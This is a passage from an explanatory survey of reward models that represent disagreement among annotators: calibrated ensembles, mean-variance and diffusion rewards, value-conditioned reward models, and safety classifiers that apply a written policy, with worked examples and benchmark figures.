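2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current prediction from the observed vote share. The result is the residual.
3. Train a new reward model to fit the residuals.
4. Add it to the ensemble and recalculate all the weights to minimize the squared error.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the error on validation data stops falling, or until the ensemble reaches a set size.

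If the first model scores A higher on the 60/40 pair, the ensemble predicts 1 and the residual is −0.4, which pushes the second model towards B. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would then fit this pair exactly. But the same weights apply to every pair, and with them two rewards can only predict 0, 0.4, 0.6 or 1, so fitting an 80/20 pair as well would require more rewards.

The experiments used ensembles of eight reward models, each starting from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and four datasets:

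| Dataset | Pairs | Who judged | Average judges per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | People | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | People | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Reward models | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | People | 7.6 | 84% |

Halpern and colleagues compared each ensemble with the best possible single reward, which always sides with the majority. On prompts held back from training, ensembles of two to four rewards had lower error than the single reward on all four datasets. The improvement tapered off at about six rewards.

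This target is easy to meet on some of the datasets. Two equally weighted rewards that order every pair in opposite ways predict 0.5 for every pair and contain no information about people's preferences. If m is the majority share, their squared error on a pair is (m − 0.5)², against (1 − m)² for the best single reward. The first is smaller by 0.75 − m, so this ensemble has the lower average error whenever the average majority share is below 75%. By the averages in the table, it would beat the best single reward easily on MultiPref and narrowly on HelpSteer2. It would lose on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR, so the results there are better evidence, although PersonalLLM contains no human votes.

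Having few annotators also limits how low the measured error can go. If the true split is 60/40 and four people vote, the observed share varies by chance, and even a perfect ensemble has an expected error of 0.6 × 0.4 / 4 = 0.06. This chance variation adds the same amount to every ensemble's expected error, so developers can still use the measured error to choose between ensembles.

The rewards within each ensemble ranked responses differently. The researchers picked a few prompts as examples and listed the top response under each of the first five rewards. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, all five top responses were cautious and neutral, but they differed in length and in whether they stressed evidence or spiritual value. When it asked for the most difficult sport, the first and fifth rewards ranked the same response highest. These differences look more like matters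 of style than clashes of values, which fits what divided annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### How many rewards are enough

Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with exact vote shares for every pair of responses, so no known algorithm can do it quickly when there are many responses. The problem is hard because each reward function ranks all the responses in a single order, which rules out some combinations of vote shares. For example, 70% of people cannot prefer A to B while 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. Any single ranking satisfies at most two of these three preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200%, and these add up to 210%. With many responses, the constraints become so numerous and complicated that even checking whether a set of vote shares is possible is NP-hard.

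About 1/(4ε) rewards are enough for an approximate solution with an error of ε, so 5 rewards can achieve 0.05 and 25 can achieve 0.01. The proof works by drawing k annotators at random and using each person's own reward function. The ensemble's prediction is then like a poll of k people, with a variance of at most 1/(4k). Since that bounds the average error over all possible draws, at least one draw must have an error within the bound. This shows that a good small ensemble exists, but developers can't build it this way because they never observe anyone's complete reward function.

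A third theorem concerns outliers, which are rewards that disagree with the population unusually often. Halpern and colleagues want to be able to remove them in case they assign high reward to behaviour that most annotators would strongly reject. The disagreement score of a reward is the probability that it orders a random pair differently from a random annotator. A reward is an outlier if its score exceeds the sum of β times the lowest achievable score and (β + 1)√ε, an allowance for the ensemble's error. For any β of at least 2, outliers make up at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. If developers remove all of them, the error of the remaining ensemble is at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

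Removing outliers can eliminate the views of a small group that consistently disagrees. Suppose 95% of annotators share one ranking and 5% hold the reverse on every pair. A perfect ensemble has two rewards, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. The majority's reward has a disagreement score of 0.05, the lowest possible, and the minority's has a score of 0.95. With β = 6, the cutoff is 0.30, so the minority's reward is removed as an outlier. The error rises only from 0 to 0.05² = 0.0025, well below the theorem's limit of 0.04, even though the ensemble no longer represents the minority. A 40% minority's reward would be kept, because its disagreement score would be 0.6 against a minimum of 0.4, and the cutoff is always at least twice the minimum.

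The disagreement score measures only how far a reward is from everyone else's, so it would not distinguish between careless annotators, people who approve of violence and members of a small religion. Pruning is optional and isn't part of the team's training procedure, but a small ensemble can leave out a minority even without pruning. If developers could draw five annotators at random, as in the proof, there would be a 77% chance that none came from the 5% group.

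### Rewards with a mean and a variance

Instead of training several models, developers can train one that outputs a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a mean-variance model, which describes each response's score by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is similar in shape to the sigmoid. For a 60/40 split, the fraction inside the brackets must be 0.253. The means could differ by 0.253 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or by 2.53 with a combined standard deviation of 10. The spread represents differences between people or between the standards they apply, so unlimited data would not remove it.

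The researchers tested the idea on a dataset in which half the comparisons favour the more helpful response and half favour the more harmless one, without telling the model which was which. In models trained on only one half, the text explained 89% (helpfulness) or 77% (harmlessness) of the variation in scores. In a model trained on both, it explained only 53%, which correctly indicates that something missing from the text was affecting the labels. The researchers also tested the model on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The model preferred a harmful response for 30.5% of these prompts when the researchers judged responses by their mean score, and for 20.3% when they used the bottom 1% of each response's score distribution instead. A standard single-score model preferred the harmful response for 25.1%.

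Zhang and colleagues improved the training by using the strength of each preference. They treat a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong one. They also trained a classification model that predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. The table shows how often each model picked the response annotators preferred, and its AUC for finding divisive pairs.

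| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean-variance, original training | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-variance, improved training | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classification | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

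The improved model finds divisive pairs better than chance without losing accuracy, but an AUC of about 0.6 is still weak.

Mean-variance models have a further problem when they learn only from which response won each comparison. Fang and colleagues point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. The size of the spread therefore means nothing by itself. The improved version avoids this problem because its fixed cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.5 set the scale of the scores.

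Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two quality thresholds, or anchors. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower one and a 50% chance of exceeding the higher one. In a normal distribution, this puts the mean at 1 and the lower threshold one standard deviation below it, so the standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are enough because they give two equations for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

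But in the experiments, the threshold labels came from another reward model or from a language model acting as a judge, so the learned spread may partly reflect how an automatic judge scores text, as well as how much people differ. With MultiPref as training data and labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the anchored model ranked 80.4% of pairs correctly on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. The same model without anchors scored 73.2%, and Bradley–Terry scored 71.7%. On a second test, PPE-P, Bradley–Terry scored slightly higher than the anchored model, 59.3% to 58.2%. Both tests check the model against a single preferred response per pair, so neither measures how well it matches a split vote.

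### Diffusion reward models

A normal distribution has only one peak, so it describes two opposed camps poorly. If half the annotators rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at 2, a rating that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. The method adds random noise to known rewards and trains a small network to predict the noise. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. Each run produces one reward, and 32 runs give a distribution that can have several peaks.

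Human ratings are often spread out in this way. When several people rated the helpfulness of the same HelpSteer2 response from 0 to 4, their ratings were at least two points apart for 43.5% of responses, and 24.3% of responses received both low and high ratings. Wang and colleagues measured how far their model's distributions were from these human ones. Lower distances are better:

| Prediction | Helpfulness, Wasserstein | Helpfulness, Manhattan | Correctness, Wasserstein | Correctness, Manhattan |
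|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 1.006 |
| Overall distribution of ratings, the same for every response | 1.030 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.994 |
| A single rating | 1.032 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 1.386 |

The diffusion model was clearly better on helpfulness. The results on correctness were mixed, since giving every response the same distribution had a slightly lower Manhattan distance than the diffusion model did. The comparison also lacks a mean-variance model that adjusts to each response, so we can't tell how much the extra peaks contribute.

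Multiple peaks become more common as people disagree more. For helpfulness, the model's output had several peaks for 63.2% of responses with both low and high ratings. But it also had several peaks for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, so multiple peaks are only weak evidence that raters split into distinct groups.

### What pairwise votes leave undetermined

Better models can't fully solve the problem, because many different populations produce the same pairwise votes. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse it for anonymous data in which annotators must choose one of two responses. They prove that such votes reveal the average preference but cannot show how much of the disagreement is stable, or how many people have no real preference. These three populations all produce a 60/40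 split:

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person gives different answers when asked twice | Would answer "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always pick A and 80% have no preference and pick at random | 48% | 40% | 80% |

A developer might want to ignore the disagreement in the first population, personalize responses for the second, and ask the third for more information. But the developer cannot tell which approach is appropriate from anonymous votes on this pair, no matter how many people vote.

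For the same reason, a well-calibrated ensemble need not contain the views of any actual group. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pairwise vote is 50/50. If the two halves instead ranked them B, A, C and C, A, B, every vote would still be 50/50. An ensemble built from the second pair of rankings would therefore be perfectly calibrated for the first population, but half its weight would be on a ranking that puts B first, which nobody in that population does. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim to find any ensemble that matches the votes, without trying to reconstruct the hidden groups.

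Stronger assumptions can make the groups recoverable. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) examines when pairwise votes determine the scores of two groups that each follow a Bradley–Terry model. With ten responses to a prompt, there are 45 pairwise vote shares but only 19 unknowns: nine score gaps for each group and the size of one group. But the recovered scores depend on the assumption that there are two such groups. Preference datasets also rarely compare so many responses to one prompt, and the version of MultiPref in the ensemble experiments has fewer than two pairs per prompt.

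Collecting different data is more reliable. The last two columns of the table separate the three populations, so developers can ask some annotators the same question twice and let people say that they have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated questions reveal how much disagreement is stable, that a no-preference option reveals how many people lack a preference, and that developers need both methods to learn both quantities. Less information can still be useful. Shirali and colleagues show that developers can approximately correct for differences between groups if they know which two labels came from the same person, even if they don't know who that person is.

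The gap between the two disagreement rates measures stable differences between people. It is 0 points in the first population, 48 in the second and 8 in the third. Few datasets have enough labels to estimate it for a single pair, but researchers can average it over many items. In Abercrombie and colleagues' small experiment, the gap was 6.1 points for offensive-language items, so about a fifth of the disagreement between annotators came from stable differences between them.

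## Reward models that take a declared value as input

Annotators' values can't be inferred from their votes alone, but developers can give a reward model a declared value along with a prompt and several candidate responses. The model then scores or ranks the responses by that value. Changing the value can change the ranking without new labels or retraining.

### How one pair gets opposite rankings

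Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad when their parents want them to stay. Response A recommends staying near the family, and response B recommends taking the job. Here are some invented scores:

| Declared value | Score of A | Score of B | Probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to family comes first | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Personal independence comes first | 1 | 4 | 0.05 |

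The probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry formula with the value v added to each score:

P(A preferred to B | v) = sigmoid(r(A, v) − r(B, v))

Without v as an input, the model has to fit both groups with a single score gap. If half the annotators hold each value, the two groups together choose A about 46% of the time, which makes that gap only −0.14.

Many value-conditioned reward models are language models that take the value as part of their prompt and generate a verdict, sometimes after reasoning. Others output only a number. Both kinds receive the value as text, and their calculation doesn't depend on where the value came from or whether anyone holds it.

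### RewardAnything

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B to rank responses by whatever principle it is given. They curated 200 principles by hand, used 150 for training and kept 50 for a test called RABench. The principles concern content, structure, tone, logic and style. For example, one favours concise language without jargon, and another detailed answers with relevant examples.

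The training labels came from language models. Several models answered each prompt while trying to follow a principle. Four strong models then each scored every response from 1 to 5 and ranked them all. An algorithm searched for the longest ordering in which enough of these four judges, such as three, supported every pairwise preference. This produced about 4,000 rankings, equivalent to 173,000 pairs.

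Yu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model writes several evaluations of the same responses, a formula scores each evaluation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Agreement with the judges' consensus counts for 85% of the score and correct formatting for 15%. Serious errors lower the score more than small ones. For example, if the judges gave three responses 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is a worse mistake than swapping the last two.

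| Model | Accuracy on RABench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| Best of three standard reward models | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| *Variants of RewardAnything* | |
| No written reasoning before the verdict | 73.9% |
| No principles in training or testing | 67.4% |
| Trained to imitate the correct evaluations | 62.3% |

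RewardAnything nearly matches GPT-4.1 on RABench despite being a much smaller model. But GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were three of the four judges whose consensus defines the right answers, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with their own judgments. Two people checked every ranking, and the team kept only those both accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also removes the most debatable cases.

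The variant without principles still orders 67.4% of pairs correctly, presumably because a well-written response satisfies many principles. Including the principle therefore raises accuracy by about 14.5 points. The model trained by imitation did worse than Qwen3-8B did before any training, and Yu and colleagues suspect it memorized its examples.

A principle can also correct a known bias. Each "hard" pair in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, contains a correct, concise response and a wrong one that is longer and better formatted. Given a principle that put factual accuracy above presentation, RewardAnything chose the correct response in 84.4% of these pairs, compared with 74.4% for Qwen3-8B and 52.6% for a leading standard reward model. Newer models have since overtaken it on general tests. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports an average of 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model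 across RM-Bench and a second benchmark, compared with 72.9% for RewardAnything. That comparison mostly tests whether the models recognize correct answers, so it doesn't show which one follows an unfamiliar principle better.

Most of RewardAnything's principles describe good writing, which people argue about less than religion or immigration. Similarly, the human-labelled PrincipleBench, which *RLBFF* (2025) introduced, covers matters such as repetition, irrelevant information and awkward phrasing, and it includes only labels on which all three annotators agreed. A model could do well on both tests and still misapply a contested value.

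### Controlling how strongly a response expresses a value

People also differ in how much a value matters to them. A reward model whose input says only that independence is good may rank the most emphatic response first, even for a user who cares about independence only a little. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches an intensity to each value, from −2 ("strongly rejects") to +2 ("strongly values"). The paper steers models that write responses, but this also required a way to score how strongly a response expresses a given value, which is close to what a value-conditioned reward model does.

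The obvious method is to have a language model rate the response from −10 to 10. Kim and colleagues found such ratings unstable, and got better results by having the model rank texts against each other:

| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the highest and lowest scores that different models gave a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Texts on which models disagreed about support or opposition | 48% | 29% |
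| Average change in score after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts supports the value more | 77.4% | 84.2% |

To score a new response, a judge model ranks it among five reference texts whose intensities are already known, and repeats this with other reference texts for a total of three rankings. A response that lands between texts at 3 and 7 gets a score in that range. The calculation uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to longer rankings. If text i has a latent score θᵢ, the probability that it comes first is

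e^θᵢ / Σⱼ e^θⱼ

where the sum runs over all the texts in the ranking. The same formula then gives the second place among the remaining texts, and so on. For three texts with latent scores of 1, 0 and −1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49. With only two texts, the formula is identical to Bradley–Terry.

Kim and colleagues tested ten models on 500 prompts and 32 values. Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shifted least, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value such as benevolence. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted most in both directions. Gemma-3 was also the judge, so its own result may be less reliable.

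The amount of control also depended on the value and on whether the target was positive or negative. Conformity barely moved in either direction. Hedonism rose with positive targets but changed little with negative ones. Security was high by default and mostly moved down.

### EVALUESTEER

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, tested reward models on contested values. They simulated users from answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in over 100 countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. Ten of its questions place a respondent on two scales. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress quality of life and participation.

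The team chose 18 value profiles from about 94,000 respondents. The profiles cover all four combinations, and each contains about 200 statements. The team paired each with all 16 style profiles, which specify whether the user prefers answers that are long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. This made 288 simulated users.

The team then matched 24 survey statements with real prompts from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. One prompt asks whether the chatbot considers family important. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote two responses that leaned towards opposite sides of the statement without quoting it, then rewrote them in different styles. Of the six comparisons for each prompt, four were between responses that differed in values and two were between responses that differed only in style.

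The benchmark has 165,888 preference pairs (288 users × 24 conversations × 4 style families × 6 comparisons), but they all come from the same 24 conversations, so the results could change with a different choice of topics.

Ghate and colleagues tested four language models as judges (GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two Skywork reward models that output scores. The eleven prompting conditions varied whether the model received the user's values, style preferences, both or neither. They also varied which of the two the model was told to prioritize and whether it reasoned in writing before answering.

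| Information about the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Full profile of values and style, best model | about 75% |
| Only the relevant value and style preferences | over 99% |

The model's default choices agreed with the simulated users 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Giving models either the values or the style preferences raised accuracy by about 12 points on average, and giving them both raised it further. Written reasoning added 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1-Mini when it had to follow values and 2 to 4 points for Qwen-2.5-7B, but didn't help Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama-3.1-8B.

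The ceiling of over 99% partly reflects how the team built the benchmark. They kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 chose the correct response every time when shown just the relevant preferences. Conversations in which a stated value left the better response in doubt were therefore likely to be excluded. Real users' values will often not settle the choice so clearly. The drop to 75% still shows that models struggle with these same easy items when the relevant statement is mixed in with some 200 others.

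### Finding the relevant value

Tests with newer models point to the same difficulty. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 2,830 questions from different users, each with a short list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. Each question had two responses, one that met these criteria and one that deliberately avoided them. Without any information about the user, the best model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. With the correct criteria, it chose correctly in 97.8% to 99.1%.

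Gemini-3-Flash had also written both responses, with the criteria in its instructions, so the benchmark's design partly explains this ceiling too. The responses also differed sharply, with people rating the chosen ones about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's criteria and the rejected ones about 1.5. The result shows that a recent model can apply a clear, relevant criterion almost perfectly when one response plainly satisfies it and the other doesn't.

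A real system usually has to infer the user's criteria first. Ma and colleagues found that general reward models were less accurate with a user's raw past questions and comments than with no profile. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded that baseline, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria for the current question. Gemini-3-Flash dates from late 2025, and stronger models have appeared since, so current models may well do better than these figures.

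### When the default leaning persists

A reward model still has preferences when no value is declared. All six models in EVALUESTEER favoured secular responses, giving little importance to God, national pride or authority, and leaned moderately towards self-expression. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Five of the six favoured verbose and confident answers, with the preference for confidence clearest in GPT-4.1-Mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise answers.

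Some of these leanings exist before any training on preferences. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Llama lean towards agency (roughly, personal achievement and independence), while those built on Gemma lean towards communion (connection with other people). The underlying language models show the same difference. So a developer who collects balanced preference data can still end up with a reward model that favours some values by default, depending on the language model they start from.

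A declared value should override the reward model's default, but it doesn't always do so completely. In EVALUESTEER, accuracy was 1 to 2 points higher for users with secular values, which means conditioning works slightly better for users whose views already match the default.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found a much larger failure in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They reversed the meaning of each criterion that clinicians had written for judging health advice and left the response unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for responses from another. Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and it also did badly when they reversed the response instead of the criterion, changing its verdict in 37.7% of cases.

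Even a perfect judge would sometimes keep its verdict when the criterion is reversed. For example, a response that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". The figures therefore overstate the problem somewhat, and they probably don't describe the best current models. But developers can easily run the same test on their own reward model. If it gives the same ranking under opposite values, it isn't using the value.

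### When values conflict

A profile can contain preferences that favor different responses. In some EVALUESTEER comparisons, one response matched the user's values but not their style preferences, and the other matched their style preferences but not their values. When the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, the models chose the response with the preferred style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The margin was 46.6 points for one of the Skywork models.

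One possible explanation is that the relevant value was harder to find, because the full profile contained about 200 value statements and only four about style. Ghate and colleagues tested this by giving the models four statements of each kind, at least one of them relevant to the conversation. The models still favored style over values. This matters especially for minority views, because a user who asks for short, warm answers could get ones that reflect somebody else's values.

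When Kim and colleagues steered models towards two similar values at once, the effects roughly added up, but when the values were opposed, one tended to dominate. In tests with five values at once, with targets of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the value with the +2 target largely determined the result, and the negative targets usually weakened a value without reversing it. Conformity could fall despite having a positive target if universalism had the +2 target.

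Developers can reduce the problem by specifying priorities. Accuracy in EVALUESTEER improved when the prompt gave the correct order of priority between values and style, and Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules worked better than vaguer ones. Somebody still has to decide on the order, and a person who fills in a survey about their values has usually not done so.

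### When the wording changes the result

Two people may hold the same value and phrase it differently. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how much wording changes the answers of 25 language models acting as judges. Each model answered the same question under two equivalent instructions, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". Models sometimes give different answers even to an identical prompt, so the researchers also repeated each instruction unchanged and subtracted this inconsistency. If a model gives the same answer 98% of the time when the wording is repeated and 90% of the time when it changes, the effect of rewording is 8 percentage points.

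Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two by more than the threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful effect. The largest drop, about three times the next largest, was in rating the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Choosing between two responses was more stable, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that rankings are steadier than ratings. None of the four tasks involves a personal value, and value words such as "fairness" may be even more sensitive to rewording.

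A good model should respond to changes in meaning and ignore changes in form. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether judges do this when given written safety policies. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Changing only the position of the policy's exceptions changed about 6% to 9%. The judges followed the policy's content, but its layout could decide the verdict on borderline items.

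### Whether the declared value describes the person's choices

Even a model that applied declared values perfectly would predict people's judgements poorly if those judgements didn't match their declared values. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using data from 1,396 PRISM participants. Before rating chatbot responses, the participants had rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety, creativity and reflecting their own values. A model with no personal information ordered 65.8% of response pairs correctly. Adding the stated priorities in four ways changed accuracy by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, with no detectable improvement.

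Participants who put more weight on a quality in the survey gave relatively higher ratings to chatbots that other people saw as strong on it. But a quality like "factual" is hard to measure from the text of a single response, and ratings depended heavily on features the survey didn't cover, especially length. More concrete statements were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and adding such feedback raised accuracy by 0.13 points. That gain is tiny, but participants had a median of only six conversations each, and nearly everybody wants most of the surveyed qualities.

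Participants changing their minds is probably not the main reason for the weak link. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to 530 of the participants after about 22 months and showed them the instructions they had written for an ideal AI, and 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences.

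## Safety models that apply a written policy

A person's stated priorities may predict their ratings poorly, but this matters less when the declared value is an operator's written policy. A safety model that applies a policy has to decide whether an item breaks the rules, rather than predict what any particular person thinks of it. Annotators do the same task in prescriptive annotation.

Many safety models learn a fixed list of harm categories, and changing the list requires collecting new labels and retraining the model. A policy-conditioned safety model instead receives the rules as input along with the content. An operator can edit the rules without retraining the model, or use the same model with different rules for a cybersecurity tool and a mental health service.

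### What goes in and what comes out

Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard*, describe a family of such models from the Chinese company Ant Group. The input is some content x (a user's message, an image, a chatbot's response or a combination) and an active policy P, which is a list of rules. The output has up to three parts:

f(x, P) → (y, z, c)

Here y is the verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", and c is the title of the broken rule, or "Safe" if there isn't one. The optional z is written reasoning about whether the content breaks each rule, taken in turn. A verdict of "safe" means only that the content breaks no active rule. For example, if the only active rule forbids medical advice, the correct verdict on a violent threat is "safe".

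Other models use the same idea with different outputs. With the model in *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), the operator writes each rule as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The model calculates a raw score for each answer and applies the sigmoid function to the difference between the two scores, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

The model flags the content if this number is above 0.5. This design gives no explanation, but it is fast because the model produces only one token.

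*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that accepts a policy as free text. The model labels the user's message and the chatbot's response separately, and can list the broken rules and explain its verdict on request. People can try to get disguised content past any of these models, so operators need other safeguards.

### Same content, different labels

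Adding a policy to the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. If every threat in the training data has the label "unsafe", the model can learn to flag threats without looking at the rules. Bai and colleagues therefore pair the same content with different policies and work out the correct label for each. Suppose a user asks how to recover from a knee operation, and a chatbot recommends three exercises:

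| Active rule | Correct label |
|---|---|
| No threats of violence | Safe |
| No medical advice | Unsafe (medical advice) |
| No medical advice, except about exercise | Safe |

A model that ignores the rules can't get all three right. To produce many such examples, the team widened or narrowed existing rules, added exemptions, and changed what evidence or intent a violation requires. They also used a language model to propose rules outside the usual harm categories, such as limits on advice about health or finance, and other models to check them. They gave the safety model sometimes the whole policy and sometimes only one rule, and varied the wording and titles, so that it could not rely on a rule's position or name.

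Bai and colleagues then trained SingGuard on labelled examples, over a million of which included written reasoning, and followed this with reinforcement learning. The correct safe-or-unsafe verdict counted for 80% of the reward and the correct rule for 20%. SingGuard's first output token is a quick verdict, and the researchers noticed that the reasoning after it could merely justify that verdict. They therefore excluded the token from the reinforcement learning updates but still rewarded a correct final answer.

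They tested the result on 2,000 examples in four equal groups. "Harmful" and "harmless" in this table refer to SingGuard's default policy, which may differ from the active one:

| Content under the default policy | Does an active rule cover it? | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B accuracy | SingGuard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Yes | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Harmful | No | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |
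| Harmless | Yes | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Harmless | No | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |

SingGuard's average accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model without this training. All of the gain came from enforcing rules that applied, and SingGuard was no better at allowing content that no rule covered.

The figures also suggest that SingGuard's decisions depended more on the rules than on whether content was normally harmful. Assuming every error on content that should pass was a false alarm, SingGuard flagged normally harmful content 75.8% of the time when a rule covered it and 27.8% when none did. For normally harmless content, the rates were 57.0% and 8.4%. An applicable rule therefore raised the flag rate by about 48 points in both cases, compared with 26 and 32 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. SingGuard still flagged normally harmful content about 19 points more often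 than normally harmless content, whether or not a rule applied. These estimates are rough because the four groups may contain different kinds of content.

These results are for the version that writes out its reasoning, which takes 7.28 seconds per item. The fast version takes 0.43 seconds and averages 72.0%. A hybrid version, which reasons only when it is not confident in its quick verdict, averages 73.8% and takes 0.67 seconds. Most of the benefit of reasoning therefore seems to come from a small share of items.

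Calvi and colleagues similarly trained their model on the same text paired with different questions. For example, a message that encourages someone to burn down a house while people sleep gets a "yes" when the question is about encouraging physical violence and a "no" when it is about a related category. Training on public safety datasets alone gave an F1 score of 61.1% on new categories. Adding the pairs raised it to 84.4%, but the same language models generated both the pairs and the validation set.

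F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that really break a rule) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, F1 is 0.62.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives results for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two publicly downloadable models that OpenAI trained to reason from a supplied policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's main internal test measures multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once, judges each text under all of them, and gets credit for a text only if every verdict matches the reference labels.

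The other two columns show F1 on public datasets. One is a moderation dataset that OpenAI released in 2022, and the other is ToxicChat, a collection of people's messages to a chatbot.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI 2022 dataset, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
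| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The last two rows show the models that OpenAI started from, so the extra training raised multi-policy accuracy by 11 to 14 points. A model can score 46.3% even if most of its individual verdicts are right. If each text came with five policies and a model judged each one correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right for 47% of texts. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies, so we can't calculate the accuracy per policy.

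The gains on the public datasets are smaller. These scores also depend on how well the policy in the prompt matches the standard the annotators used. For the 2022 dataset, OpenAI used its internal policies and adapted one of them to allow for later changes. For ToxicChat, it wrote a short prompt based on some of those policies. A model that followed this prompt correctly could still lose points where ToxicChat's annotators had used a different standard.

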